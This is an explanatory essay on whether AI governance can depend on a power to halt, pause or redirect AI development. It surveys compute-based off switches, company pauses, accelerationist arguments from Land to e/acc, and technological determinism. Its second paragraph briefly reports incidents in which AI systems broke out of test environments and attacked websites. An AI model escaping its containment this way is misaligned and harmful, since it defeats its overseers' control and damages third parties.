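# Can AI governance rest on the power to halt or redirect AI development?

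## What does it mean for AI governance to rest on the power to halt?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, company policies and technical checks meant to keep artificial intelligence safe and its makers accountable. Much of it deals with everyday matters such as privacy and faulty products, but part of it addresses the worry that AI systems may become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them. Plans for that case tend to assume that some institution could stop, delay or redirect AI development if the danger grew too great. Accelerationists, who hold that nobody can slow technological change or that nobody should, reply that no institution has this power. If they are right, many of these plans rest on a false assumption.

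The dispute became practical in 2026. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported several incidents in which AI systems broke out of their test environments and attacked websites. The familiar obstacles to a slowdown were competition between companies, a reluctant US government, and China.

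### What there is to stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A company makes one through training, in which software runs a program on an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjusts a very large number of values in the program to improve its performance. The longest and most expensive stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities. The final values, called weights, are stored as a computer file. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

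Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one elementary step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for a hundred days, together they perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A group with only a hundred such chips would need 27 years to do the same amount, which is roughly why frontier training happens only in very large data centres.

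Most plans for stopping AI target training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would know where to look. Inspection becomes much harder once a model exists, because the weights of the largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. Nobody yet knows how a developer could prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model would cost far less than containing one afterwards. He adds that the sharp distinction between training and inference (running the model)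 depends on present methods. Some models already become more capable by running for longer, and a model that could do AI research by itself might speed up progress through inference alone.

### Halt, pause and redirect

People use "stop", "pause" and "slow down" almost interchangeably in this debate, which causes a good deal of confusion.

A **halt** is an open-ended stop to the development of more capable AI, though existing systems may stay in use. One example would be a treaty with no expiry date that forbade all training above a fixed amount of compute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a similar halt that would also cover the deployment of frontier systems. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. Their moratorium would last, possibly for decades,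 until the field had "justified confidence" that it could go on without catastrophe. It is open-ended in practice because nobody could say today what would meet that condition. Barnett and Scher admit that they do not yet know all the technical problems researchers would have to solve first.

A **pause** is a stop with a stated end, either a date or a condition to be met. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model in November 2026 by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei warned that he would extend the delay if the security work had not progressed enough by then. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two academics describe a much longer pause, of about ten years, which they and more than twenty co-authors would build into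 the hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that are useful only for running existing ones.

To **redirect** AI is to change which systems companies build, or in what order, without stopping development. For example, *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would let development continue but require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety work, with outside auditors checking that they did.

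Unlike all of these, which are events, the **capacity to halt** is an ability. An actor has it if that actor could bring about a halt by choosing to, even if it never does. Barnett and Scher call the technical, legal and institutional equipment this requires an "Off Switch". They concede that there is currently no political will for a halt, so they mainly ask governments to keep the option open. They point out that governments could build the switch without committing to use it or agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

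Barnett argues that redirecting AI development requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it, though redirecting may be the more modest option politically. A government that wants companies to use certain safety techniques, or to go slowly in certain kinds of research, has to be able to see what they are training. If it also fears falling behind a rival state, it will want to see what is happening there too. Doubts about the capacity to halt therefore also apply to much of what is considered moderate regulation. Barnett makes an exception for governments that accept much less certainty, for instance by relying on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety procedures.

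### The sceptic's argument

The argument is aimed at three kinds of programme. The first is an international ban, under which states would prohibit training above a compute threshold and check each other's compliance. The second is a promise by companies to stop work when a model reaches a set level of danger. In the scheme described in *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, a developer whose model fails a test must pause, and its competitors must pause related work too. The third is a state power to forbid a model, which would let a regulator ban the release of a system it judged too dangerous. Amodei proposed such a power for US federal law in November 2026.

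To each of them the sceptic makes the same reply:

1. The programme works only if someone can stop or redirect AI.
2. No one can.
3. So the programme cannot work.

The argument has a valid form, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. Any flaw must be in the premises or the wording.

Amodei is not an accelerationist, but he stated the second premise unusually plainly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't follow it, others will get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, he expected authoritarian states to carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is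 no means of enforcement.

By September he was writing that the industry "must slow the pace", in a post reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the January essay already allowed for a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny advanced chips to autocracies and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. In September he reasoned that the risks had turned out to call for more prudence, which addresses how much slowing is needed but leaves open how much he now thinks is possible.

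### No duty to do the impossible

Taken literally, the argument's conclusion is only a prediction that the programme will fail. People who use it usually also want to conclude that nobody ought to pursue the programme and nobody deserves blame for ignoring it. To reach that conclusion, they rely on a principle of moral philosophy, "ought implies can", which holds that a person cannot have a duty to do what is impossible for that person. By this principle, a government has no duty to halt AI if nothing it could do would halt it, just as I have no duty to be in two cities at once.

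The principle is harder to apply in politics than it looks. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) discusses the philosopher David Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss. You will almost certainly never do it, but it is easy, so you could not plead inability if morality required it. Estlund therefore calls an action feasible for someone who would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up, which means that unwillingness is not an excuse except in pathological cases.

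Carey accepts this for deciding whom to blame, but he thinks unwillingness has to count when deciding what to plan for. His example is a campaign against the death penalty. If the campaigners know that voters will be persuaded by the cost of executions but not by an appeal to human dignity, it would be irresponsible to plan as though the voters were better people. The voters could still vote for the right reasons, and may deserve blame if they don't, but it isn't feasible for the campaigners to get them to do so.

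If it is true that no government will ever agree to halt AI development, an advocate has good reason to take that seriously when deciding where to spend the next five years. But a head of government cannot use it as an excuse for refusing, because that refusal is what makes it true.

People who cannot do something now may still be to blame if they could have kept it possible earlier and neglected to. Carey traces the blame to the time when they had the choice. A government that could not halt AI in 2035 because it had let untracked chips spread in the 2020s would be in this position.

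Philosophers disagree about how far "ought implies can" applies. The abstract of *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?* (2016) describes two conflicting reactions to demands that people cannot bring themselves to meet. Such demands seem unworldly, but dropping them seems to let people "off the hook". In *Political Feasibility is Political*, Spiekermann holds that theorists who use the principle to refute political proposals have misunderstood it, because they present something as a conceptual limit when it is not one.

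### What "cannot", "stop" and "rest on" might mean

Much of the disagreement arises because sceptics who say AI development "cannot" be halted may mean different things. They may mean that a halt is physically impossible. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks that control through compute would probably become infeasible, whatever governments wanted. They may mean that a halt is economically impossible because no company can bear the cost. Geo News reports that, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, none of the leading companies will risk easing off alone. But a cost that would ruin a company that stopped alone may be tolerable if its rivals stop too. Or they may mean that a halt is politically impossible. President Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as "negative forces", several Republicans fear handing the race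 to China, and China is wary of rules written in Washington.

Amodei's January passage combines all of these: a simple recipe, an enormous prize, and rivals who will not agree. Each needs its own evidence, and some last longer than others. Carey reports a distinction between "hard" constraints, which are permanent features of the world, and "soft" ones, which people can in principle remove. A plan that mistakes a soft constraint for a hard one is too pessimistic and can permanently close off better options.

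"No one can stop AI" may be true of every actor individually but false of a group. A company can stop its own training, and a state can forbid training within its borders, but stopping AI development everywhere would take several states together. Whether the group could act as one is a separate question. Estlund's test depends on what would happen if someone tried, but it does not specify who has to try.

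By "stop", the sceptic may mean stopping for ever or stopping for long enough. A history of technologies that somebody eventually built would be evidence against stopping for ever, but would reveal little about whether they could be delayed for long enough. How long is enough depends on the programme. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Barnett and Scher have decades in mind. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on research as well as on chips, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A six-week delay at one company is therefore poor evidence that a thirty-year moratorium could hold, but doubts about such a long moratorium are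 not a good reason to reject a short delay.

"Rest on" is the least obvious of these, as it can mean two things. A programme may have no effect until someone uses the power to halt. The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* is an example, since it consists of stops, one each time a model fails its tests. But a programme may also rest on a power that is seldom used. A health inspector who can close restaurants closes few of them, and kitchens are cleaner because the inspector could. Similarly, a regulator able to forbid a model might seldom do so, and companies might still take its testing rules seriously. Barnett and Scher describe a harsher version among states, in which each threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects and the threat alone might keep progress slow. They regard that arrangement as reckless and do not endorse it.

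A power held in reserve must exist, or at least the people it is meant to restrain must believe that it does. If every developer knew that the regulator could not enforce a ban, the rules that depend on the ban would also lose their force. The sceptic's second premise therefore threatens both sorts of programme, but it has to be true in a stronger sense to defeat one that holds the power in reserve. The sceptic can defeat a plan that requires a halt this year by showing that no major government will order one in that time, but to defeat a plan that keeps the power for emergencies, the sceptic has to show that governments could not use it even after something had frightened them badly.

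## What do accelerationists say about stopping technology?

Accelerationism began among Marxists who suspected that the way to end capitalism was to intensify it. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether a revolutionary should favour poor countries withdrawing from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised, or everyone going further into it to "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche. They leaned towards going further. They thought that capitalism keeps dissolving settled forms of life, which they called deterritorialization, and that this might not yet have gone far enough.

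*A Marxist heresy?*, a review essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, traces this to the mood after the protests of May 1968, when part of the French left had lost faith in state planning and the Communist Party. Marx had made a similar argument in an 1848 speech, in which he supported free trade because it was destructive and would hasten the revolution.

In the 1990s Nick Land, then a philosopher at the University of Warwick, adopted this vocabulary and eventually gave up hope that anything would come after capitalism. He led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of graduate students, artists and philosophers who expected digital technology to overturn society. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), an essay in The New Yorker, describes his 1994 talk "Meltdown", in which markets learn to manufacture intelligence while politics "tries to get a grip". The talk's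 best-known line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near future." Land later left academia, moved to Shanghai and became an influential writer of the anti-democratic right.

The critic Benjamin Noys, an opponent of this line of thought, coined the name "accelerationism" for it, in a 2010 book according to *A Marxist heresy?* and in 2008 according to The New Yorker. In a passage that e-flux quotes, he called its French founders "an exotic variant of la politique du pire", the strategy of making things worse in the hope that they will then get better.

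### Land's argument

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) explains why he thought the process had escaped everyone's control. He starts from the engineering concept of feedback. In negative feedback, the response corrects any drift, as a thermostat does by switching the heating off when a room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. In positive feedback, the response amplifies the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl.

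Land argues that capitalism is a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other". Roughly, sales pay for better machines, which make cheaper goods, which sell in greater numbers, and the profits pay for still better machines. The more of its own inputs this loop supplies, the less it depends on what anyone wants from it. Land concludes that capitalism has no purpose except to grow, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

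Land thinks no one is in control of the economy, so he does not see regulation as a way to steer it. He counts whatever slows or softens the loop among its "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions". In another text, quoted in *A Marxist heresy?*, he names the state as the most obvious source of such interference.

Finally, Land argues that the time available for a decision shrinks as the process speeds up, although people tend to assume that they will always have about as long to think as before. He suspects that when the public starts to discuss acceleration, it will be "just in time to be too late". Suppose a parliament needs two years to get from the first alarm to a working law. If a new technology takes ten years to spread, the law arrives with eight years to spare. If the technology takes eighteen months, the same law arrives six months late, even though the parliament is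 no slower.

In these terms, an institution that hopes to halt AI is trying to act as a thermostat. It has to notice when development goes off course, agree on a response and act before the situation changes again, and it has less time on each round. The shrinking time is the biggest problem for plans that hold the power to halt in reserve until something has badly frightened governments, because if Land is right, by then it will be too late for anyone to use that power.

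The accelerationists' best point is that the time available to make decisions is shrinking, and people who are not accelerationists have made it too. *A Marxist heresy?* cites the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who observes that financial markets now complete transactions in fractions of a second and that nation states have become too slow to steer them. But US stock exchanges get around this problem by suspending trading automatically when prices fall by a set percentage, so nobody has to deliberate during the fall. Shrinking decision time doesn't prove that deciding is useless, but it is a good reason to decide early and write down in advance what will trigger action.

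The existence of a feedback loop does not show that brakes on capitalism must fail, as Land claims. Positive feedback is common, and it usually stops. Fires run out of fuel, and epidemics run out of people to infect. Land illustrates runaway processes with the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear power station also runs on a chain reaction, which operators hold steady with control rods. Land would have to show that the brakes are weaker than the loop, and on this his essay offers little more than the remark that history has at least "simulated" a vindication of his view.

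He also writes that anything able to feed acceleration consistently "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". By that definition, "capital accelerates" is true whatever happens, just as "bachelors are unmarried" is. It therefore doesn't show whether anyone can slow down particular companies, investors and chip factories.

### Redirecting technology away from capitalism

Land's claim that technology and capitalism are one process provoked a reply from the left. In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams accept that capitalism once drove technology forward but argue that it now holds technology back. They point to patent wars and to consumer gadgets that improve only marginally. They add that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day in 1930, but work has instead spread into the rest of life.

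They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalist societies move very fast, but only inside limits that never change. The acceleration they want is "navigational", meaning that people explore where technology could go and choose among the possibilities. They would keep the existing infrastructure and repurpose it "towards common ends". Their model is Project Cybersyn, socialist Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to help manage the economy with computers and economic models. They want to combine central planning with looser networks, and they define real democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery".

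Srnicek and Williams want to redirect technology, not halt it. They compare a left that merely resists to Canute, the king who in legend ordered the tide to stay out.

Land replies that left-accelerationists can separate technology from capitalism only by "a wholly artificial distinction". For him, capital is whatever makes society accelerate, so a socialist project would either fail to accelerate anything or turn out to be capital. By 2017 he thought left-accelerationism had reverted to ordinary socialism.

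Land's reply depends on his definition of capital. The Soviet Union put the first man in space without private investors, yet under Land's definition its space programme would have to count as capital. His opponents use the word to mean something else, private ownership and production for profit, which people can in principle separate from rockets and computers.

A more modest version of his reply has some force. Engineers at profit-seeking firms build things suited to making profits, and these may be hard to use for other ends. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is an awkward example for left-accelerationists. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, Noys observes that they treat it as a new extreme of technology but can't bring themselves to endorse it. Franco Berardi, also on the left, objects that acceleration by itself only makes capital more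 powerful, according to the abstract of *Critique of Accelerationism*.

*A Marxist heresy?* finds a worse gap in the manifesto. Steering technology is different from speeding it up, and someone has to do it. The manifesto mentions rebuilding "various forms of class power" and founding an intellectual network, but leaves unclear who would take over the infrastructure, or when. Anyone who hopes to redirect AI has the same problem. Barnett argued that redirecting AI takes largely the same inspection and control as halting it, so an actor strong enough to repurpose the world's data centres could probably also switch off many of them. Left-accelerationists need the power that Land says nobody has, and they don't explain where it would come from.

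### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, came out of the technology industry. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members have done much to raise concern about AI risk. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, dates e/acc's launch to a May 2022 tweet from Beff Jezos, an account belonging to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July, Beff Jezos and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

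The notes begin with Jeremy England's work in physics on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter with a source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of it. The two writers infer from this that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They treat life and intelligence as products of this tendency. They also call capitalism a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whoever makes use of them, and they credit Land with a similar idea. They want people to follow "the will of the universe" and speed the process up.

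In the notes, they argue that regulation slows improvement by making companies more alike. The argument relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which in their summary states that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population has one offspring each and the other half has three, and each offspring later has as many as its parent did. The average is two. In the next generation, the more fertile kind makes up three quarters of the population, and the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had had two offspring, the average would have stayed at two.

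The theorem describes populations in which failures are small and the rest of the population survives. It gives no reason to expect safety from an experiment that could kill the whole population, which is what people who want to halt AI fear.

The notes add that central control of a complex society is "practically impossible" because regulators see only part of what is going on and have to simplify it into models that a human can follow, and because corruption at the top spreads downwards. These are serious objections to steering an economy towards a chosen result, but they apply less well to a halt, which requires much less knowledge. A regulator enforcing a ban on large training runs, for example, would need to know where the chips are but would not need to predict what the models would have done.

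The best-known text of this kind is by a venture capitalist. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, borrows from Land the phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. He describes the machine much as Land does, as an upward spiral in which advances feed further advances. His evaluation of it is close to the opposite of Land's:

| | Land | Andreessen |
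|---|---|---|
| Relation to people | Mankind is a "temporary host" | "It serves us" |
| Purpose | None beyond growth | Material abundance for everyone |
| Need for supporters | The process runs by itself | It needs "conscious and deliberate propulsion" |

The e/acc notes fall somewhere between the two. They are as cheerful as Andreessen, but they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which means accepting non-human successors. Longtime followers of the debate were unimpressed by the revival. Xenogothic's blog post *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls e/acc "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism".

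Andreessen differs most from Land over whether the machine needs help. He writes that the spiral "never ends", but a few lines later he calls for deliberate effort "to ensure" that it continues for ever. Land's process requires no such effort. Andreessen also gives an example of a technology that was held back. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear power plants by the year 2000, and the United States did not build them because, in Andreessen's words, "bad ideas" had "effectively outlawed fission". He fears that the same ideas will be used against fusion. If he is right about fission, a rich capitalist country held back an enormously valuable technology for fifty years, even though techno-capital was operating at full strength around it.

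### "Cannot" and "should not"

These texts mix a prediction that nobody can stop acceleration with a judgement that nobody should. Neither follows from the other. Nobody can stop the sun from eventually burning out, but that doesn't make it a good thing. Banning penicillin in the 1940s would have been wrong, even though a government could have done it. A contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that many e/acc supporters think of slowing AI as something like banning penicillin, a comparison that makes sense only if a ban would work.

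Andreessen's case is nearly all judgement. He believes that slowing AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". His manifesto also lists enemies, and *Techno Optimist Manifesto*, a redacted version by the artist Grosser, leaves one of its lines legible: "Our enemy is deceleration, de-growth, depopulation". Both objections assume that efforts to slow technology can work, since ineffective efforts would cause no such deaths and give him little reason to oppose them.

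Supporters of e/acc make both claims. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes their manifesto as declaring that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", while the notes criticize over-regulation because it "slows down progress". A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that when e/acc supporters are told the universe's tendencies aren't good merely because they are the universe's, they answer that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. This is an opponent's account, so it deserves some caution, but the temptation it describes is real, because someone who holds both claims can retreat to either when the other is under attack.

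Accelerationists can consistently believe that AI is unstoppable and still campaign against regulation. The best argument available to them is that attempts to stop AI fail in the long run but do harm in the meantime. The notes suggest this view when they call top-down control counter-productive "on sufficiently long timescales". Suppose that an AI-designed treatment would save a million lives a year, and that regulation delays it by five years. The treatment still arrives, but five million people die whom it would have saved.

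This answer is coherent, but it concedes that people can delay AI by years, and many of the programmes that sceptics attack propose nothing more. The argument then depends on how many lives a delay would save, by giving researchers time to make AI safer, and how many would be lost because of it. Andreessen counts only the lives lost. Many e/acc supporters can ignore the lives a delay might save because, as the LessWrong contributor explains, they consider a rogue AI vanishingly unlikely, but nothing in the theory of acceleration supports that view of the risk.

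Accelerationists could also answer that their campaign is part of what makes the outcome certain. A general may be sure of victory because he knows his soldiers will fight, but he still needs them to fight. The aims of e/acc given in the notes, to acknowledge the underlying principle and to "help its acceleration", come close to this answer. The answer is logical, but regulators and protesters are products of the same universe, and their efforts count too. If the result depends on what people do, the claim that nobody can stop AI is a forecast about which side will prove stronger, and it needs evidence about both sides.

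Land mostly avoids the puzzle, because he does little campaigning. He writes that accelerationists of the "colder variants" tend to laugh at people who want something done. The New Yorker reports that at a party for him in San Francisco in early 2026, the musician Grimes said she felt "an incredible urge to make it stop". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". This is a prediction about what people will come to want. By Estlund's test of feasibility, it would show that people won't stop AI, but not whether they could.

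### A goal for history

An essay in Compact objects that Land's theory is teleological, meaning that it gives history a predetermined goal that justifies everything leading up to it. The essay calls him "far too optimistic" for this reason, even though the goal is human extinction. It contrasts his view with Freud's death drive, which it interprets as a process that always misses its end point.

Land could object that he explicitly denies that the process has any purpose. In the 2017 essay, it "grows in order to grow". A feedback loop, like a spreading fire, can move in a definite direction without aiming at anything.

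That defence works for the loop but leaves out much of what Land has written about it. In 1993 he described capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human resources. According to The New Yorker, he was still explaining in San Francisco that history has a destination, though not one meant for humans. A loop produces only a tendency, which holds while the fuel lasts and nothing damps it, so it cannot make a destination inevitable. Land gets his most confident predictions by switching between the loop and the destination. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* accepts many of his claims, including that capital is a force beyond any individual's control, but rejects the idea that the outcome is settled. The columnist calls it a trajectory that people constructed, partly through failures of policy and regulation.

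The objection applies even more plainly to e/acc, whose notes refer openly to the universe's will. A reader commenting under the notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will be useful to younger organisms. The physics is also too general to support their argument. Stars turn free energy into entropy on a vast scale without any help from companies. Even if the tendency were real, it would operate over cosmic spans of time, and no one could use it to predict whether a particular AI model will exist in 2027 or in 2047.

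### What became of the movement

In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, published in November, Noys (2025) returns to the subject and reports that left accelerationism has faded into "more sober and restrained forms" and that fewer and fewer people claim the label. He finds that accelerationism survives on the violent far right and, as e/acc, in the upper levels of the corporate world. Some on the violent far right use the term for attacks intended to bring on a wider conflict, which has little to do with technology. In e/acc, accelerationism "converges with the capitalist marketplace". He argues that both show that the right-wing strain persists.

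Noys blames the movement's decline partly on its failure to think critically about technology. He thinks it was right to challenge the left's fear of machines but mostly replaced that fear with enthusiasm. He compares it to Italian Futurism, the early twentieth-century art movement that worshipped speed, and argues that both turned technology "from a social reality into a mythic force". People who see technology this way stop asking who controls it. Noys has long opposed accelerationism and his history is partisan, but it fits the texts. Land leaves control to the process, Andreessen leaves it to the market, and Srnicek and Williams want to take control but can't name who would exercise it.

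Accelerationist ideas still attract interest where AI is made. About a hundred people came to the San Francisco party, and many of those who gathered around Land late in the evening said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted to know what would happen next. Earlier, on stage, Land had told the audience that "muddling through" is "the world that we are now living in", a surprisingly mild description from someone who had written that events now move too fast for thought.

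## Is the course of AI already fixed?

If the claim that nobody can stop AI is a forecast, it needs evidence, and the accelerationists offered little. Three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, have made the fullest attempt to supply some. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers can only delay its arrival. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*, who wants governments to build an off switch.)

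The company stands to profit from full automation, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. That is a good reason to check the essay's evidence, which is mostly about the history of invention.

### From the tech tree to full automation

The argument has five steps:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon invents it.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same technologies when they face the same problems.
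3. If a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that can replace human workers gives such an advantage.
5. So somebody will build it.

Barnett and colleagues call the dependencies between technologies a "tech tree", a term from strategy games. Nobody could have invented the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they could generate electricity. On this view, inventors discover technologies but don't determine which ones depend on which.

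Some societies have held technologies back. The essay argues that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, gas and dams do the same job for nearly the same price, whereas nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. The three founders accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. Historians can test this rule against the record of restrained technologies, because it predicts which ones people should be unable to refuse.

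To apply the rule to AI, they compare an inventor who gives a human cleaner a better tool, such as a vacuum cleaner, with one who builds a robot that does the whole job. Every room still needs a person if cleaners use the tool, but a factory can make a thousand copies of the robot to clean a thousand rooms at once. The same reasoning applies to almost any job, so they expect that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them in the long run, and that a country that refuses to adopt AI that replaces workers will fall far behind.

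They do concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and that only giving it up altogether "seems to be beyond our capabilities".

### Inventions made twice

The best evidence for the tech tree is that different people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method smelters still use to make aluminium, which is to pass an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a US patent application for a telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice that Gray meant to apply for a patent) for one the same day.

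Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that those made only once need explaining.

These cases show that if Hall had died in childhood, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But they don't show that knowledge alone produces an invention. Bell and Gray had both been looking for a way to send several telegraph messages down one wire, which American telegraph companies badly wanted. Whittle and von Ohain worked in countries that were rearming. Each pair shared a market or a military need as well as the same science, so we can't tell from these examples what would have happened if the science had been ready but nobody had wanted the product, or if the law had forbidden it.

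The sample is also a problem, because a list of inventions that two people made cannot include a technology that nobody made. To find out whether inventions follow quickly once they become possible, a historian would have to list everything that was possible in, say, 1700 and count how much of it people soon built. That would be very hard, and some of the delays between an invention becoming possible and someone building it would be long. A balloon that can lift a person needs little more than cloth, rope and a fire, but as far as anyone knows nobody flew in one until 1783.

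The gap is short in the essay's own example from AI. From the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, the essay infers that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This fits the essay's theory but is a problem for its conclusion, because if a model can appear only once enough chips exist, whoever controls the supply of chips has some control over when it appears.

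Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is needed, but it doesn't show that no rule could work, as many people believe. Suppose ten teams are working on an invention, and each independently has a one in five chance of succeeding in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If one team drops out for moral reasons, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 per cent. If instead all ten continue, but a law makes the work so difficult that each team's chance falls to one in fifty, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

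The difference is that the law affects every team at once. When several teams are working on the same invention, the others can continue if one fails, but having more teams doesn't help if something stops them all. Hall and Héroult's case is evidence about the loss of one team. Neither faced a law against smelting aluminium, so their case doesn't show how well such a law would have worked.

A determinist can answer that a chance of 18 per cent a year adds up. After ten years under the law, the chance that at least one team has succeeded is back to about 87 per cent. This is a fair point, and it illustrates the essay's concession in numbers, since the law only means that reaching that chance takes ten years instead of one. Whether a real law could reach every team depends on how many teams there are and how easily they can hide.

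### The Aztecs and the Spanish

When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the people he met had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that both societies had irrigated and terraced farms, cities laid out on a grid around a central plaza, dyed cotton, currency, monumental stone buildings, a monarch, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. They compare these similarities to those between the eyes of vertebrates and the eyes of cephalopods such as octopuses. The two kinds of eye evolved separately, but both have a lens, an iris and a retina. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

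One could just as easily list differences. The Aztecs had no iron tools, guns, ocean-going ships or carts, and these mattered a great deal in 1519. Such a comparison needs a way to decide in advance which similarities and differences count, and the essay doesn't have one.

The essay includes the wheel among the things that distant civilisations invented independently. People in ancient Mexico did put wheels on small clay figures, but they had no horses or oxen to pull a cart, and they didn't use wheels for transport. A determinist can reasonably say that this confirms the theory, because people adopt what works for them. But if so, what a society does with a technology depends on its circumstances as well as on the tech tree, and those circumstances include its laws.

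The timing also varies widely. Cities appeared in Mesopotamia two or three thousand years before they did in Mexico. If two societies can arrive at the same technology thousands of years apart, their eventual convergence is not an argument against a thirty-year moratorium.

### Competition as the driving force

So the argument depends mostly on competition. The essay refers to "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives", as though both were equally fixed. In Carey's terms, physical constraints are hard and incentives are soft. Parliaments can't change the melting point of aluminium oxide, but they do change incentives whenever they pass a tax, a subsidy or a rule on who pays for damage.

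Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on the political scientist Allan Dafoe to distinguish a strong and a weak form of technological determinism. In the strong form, technology develops by its own internal logic and determines how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technology's momentum matters more. The weak form is easier to believe, but its proponents have to explain where that momentum comes from.

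The most plausible account, military–economic adaptationism, resembles natural selection. Societies adopt or reject technologies for many reasons, including religion, taste and accident. When a choice makes one society richer or better armed than its neighbours, they copy it, lose trade to it or lose a war to it. Eventually the technologies that confer wealth and military power are everywhere, and it looks as if they had spread by themselves. No one has to intend this, and a ruler who hates the new weapons may have to buy them anyway. This is a better explanation than Land's feedback loop because it identifies who applies the pressure and what happens to those who refuse.

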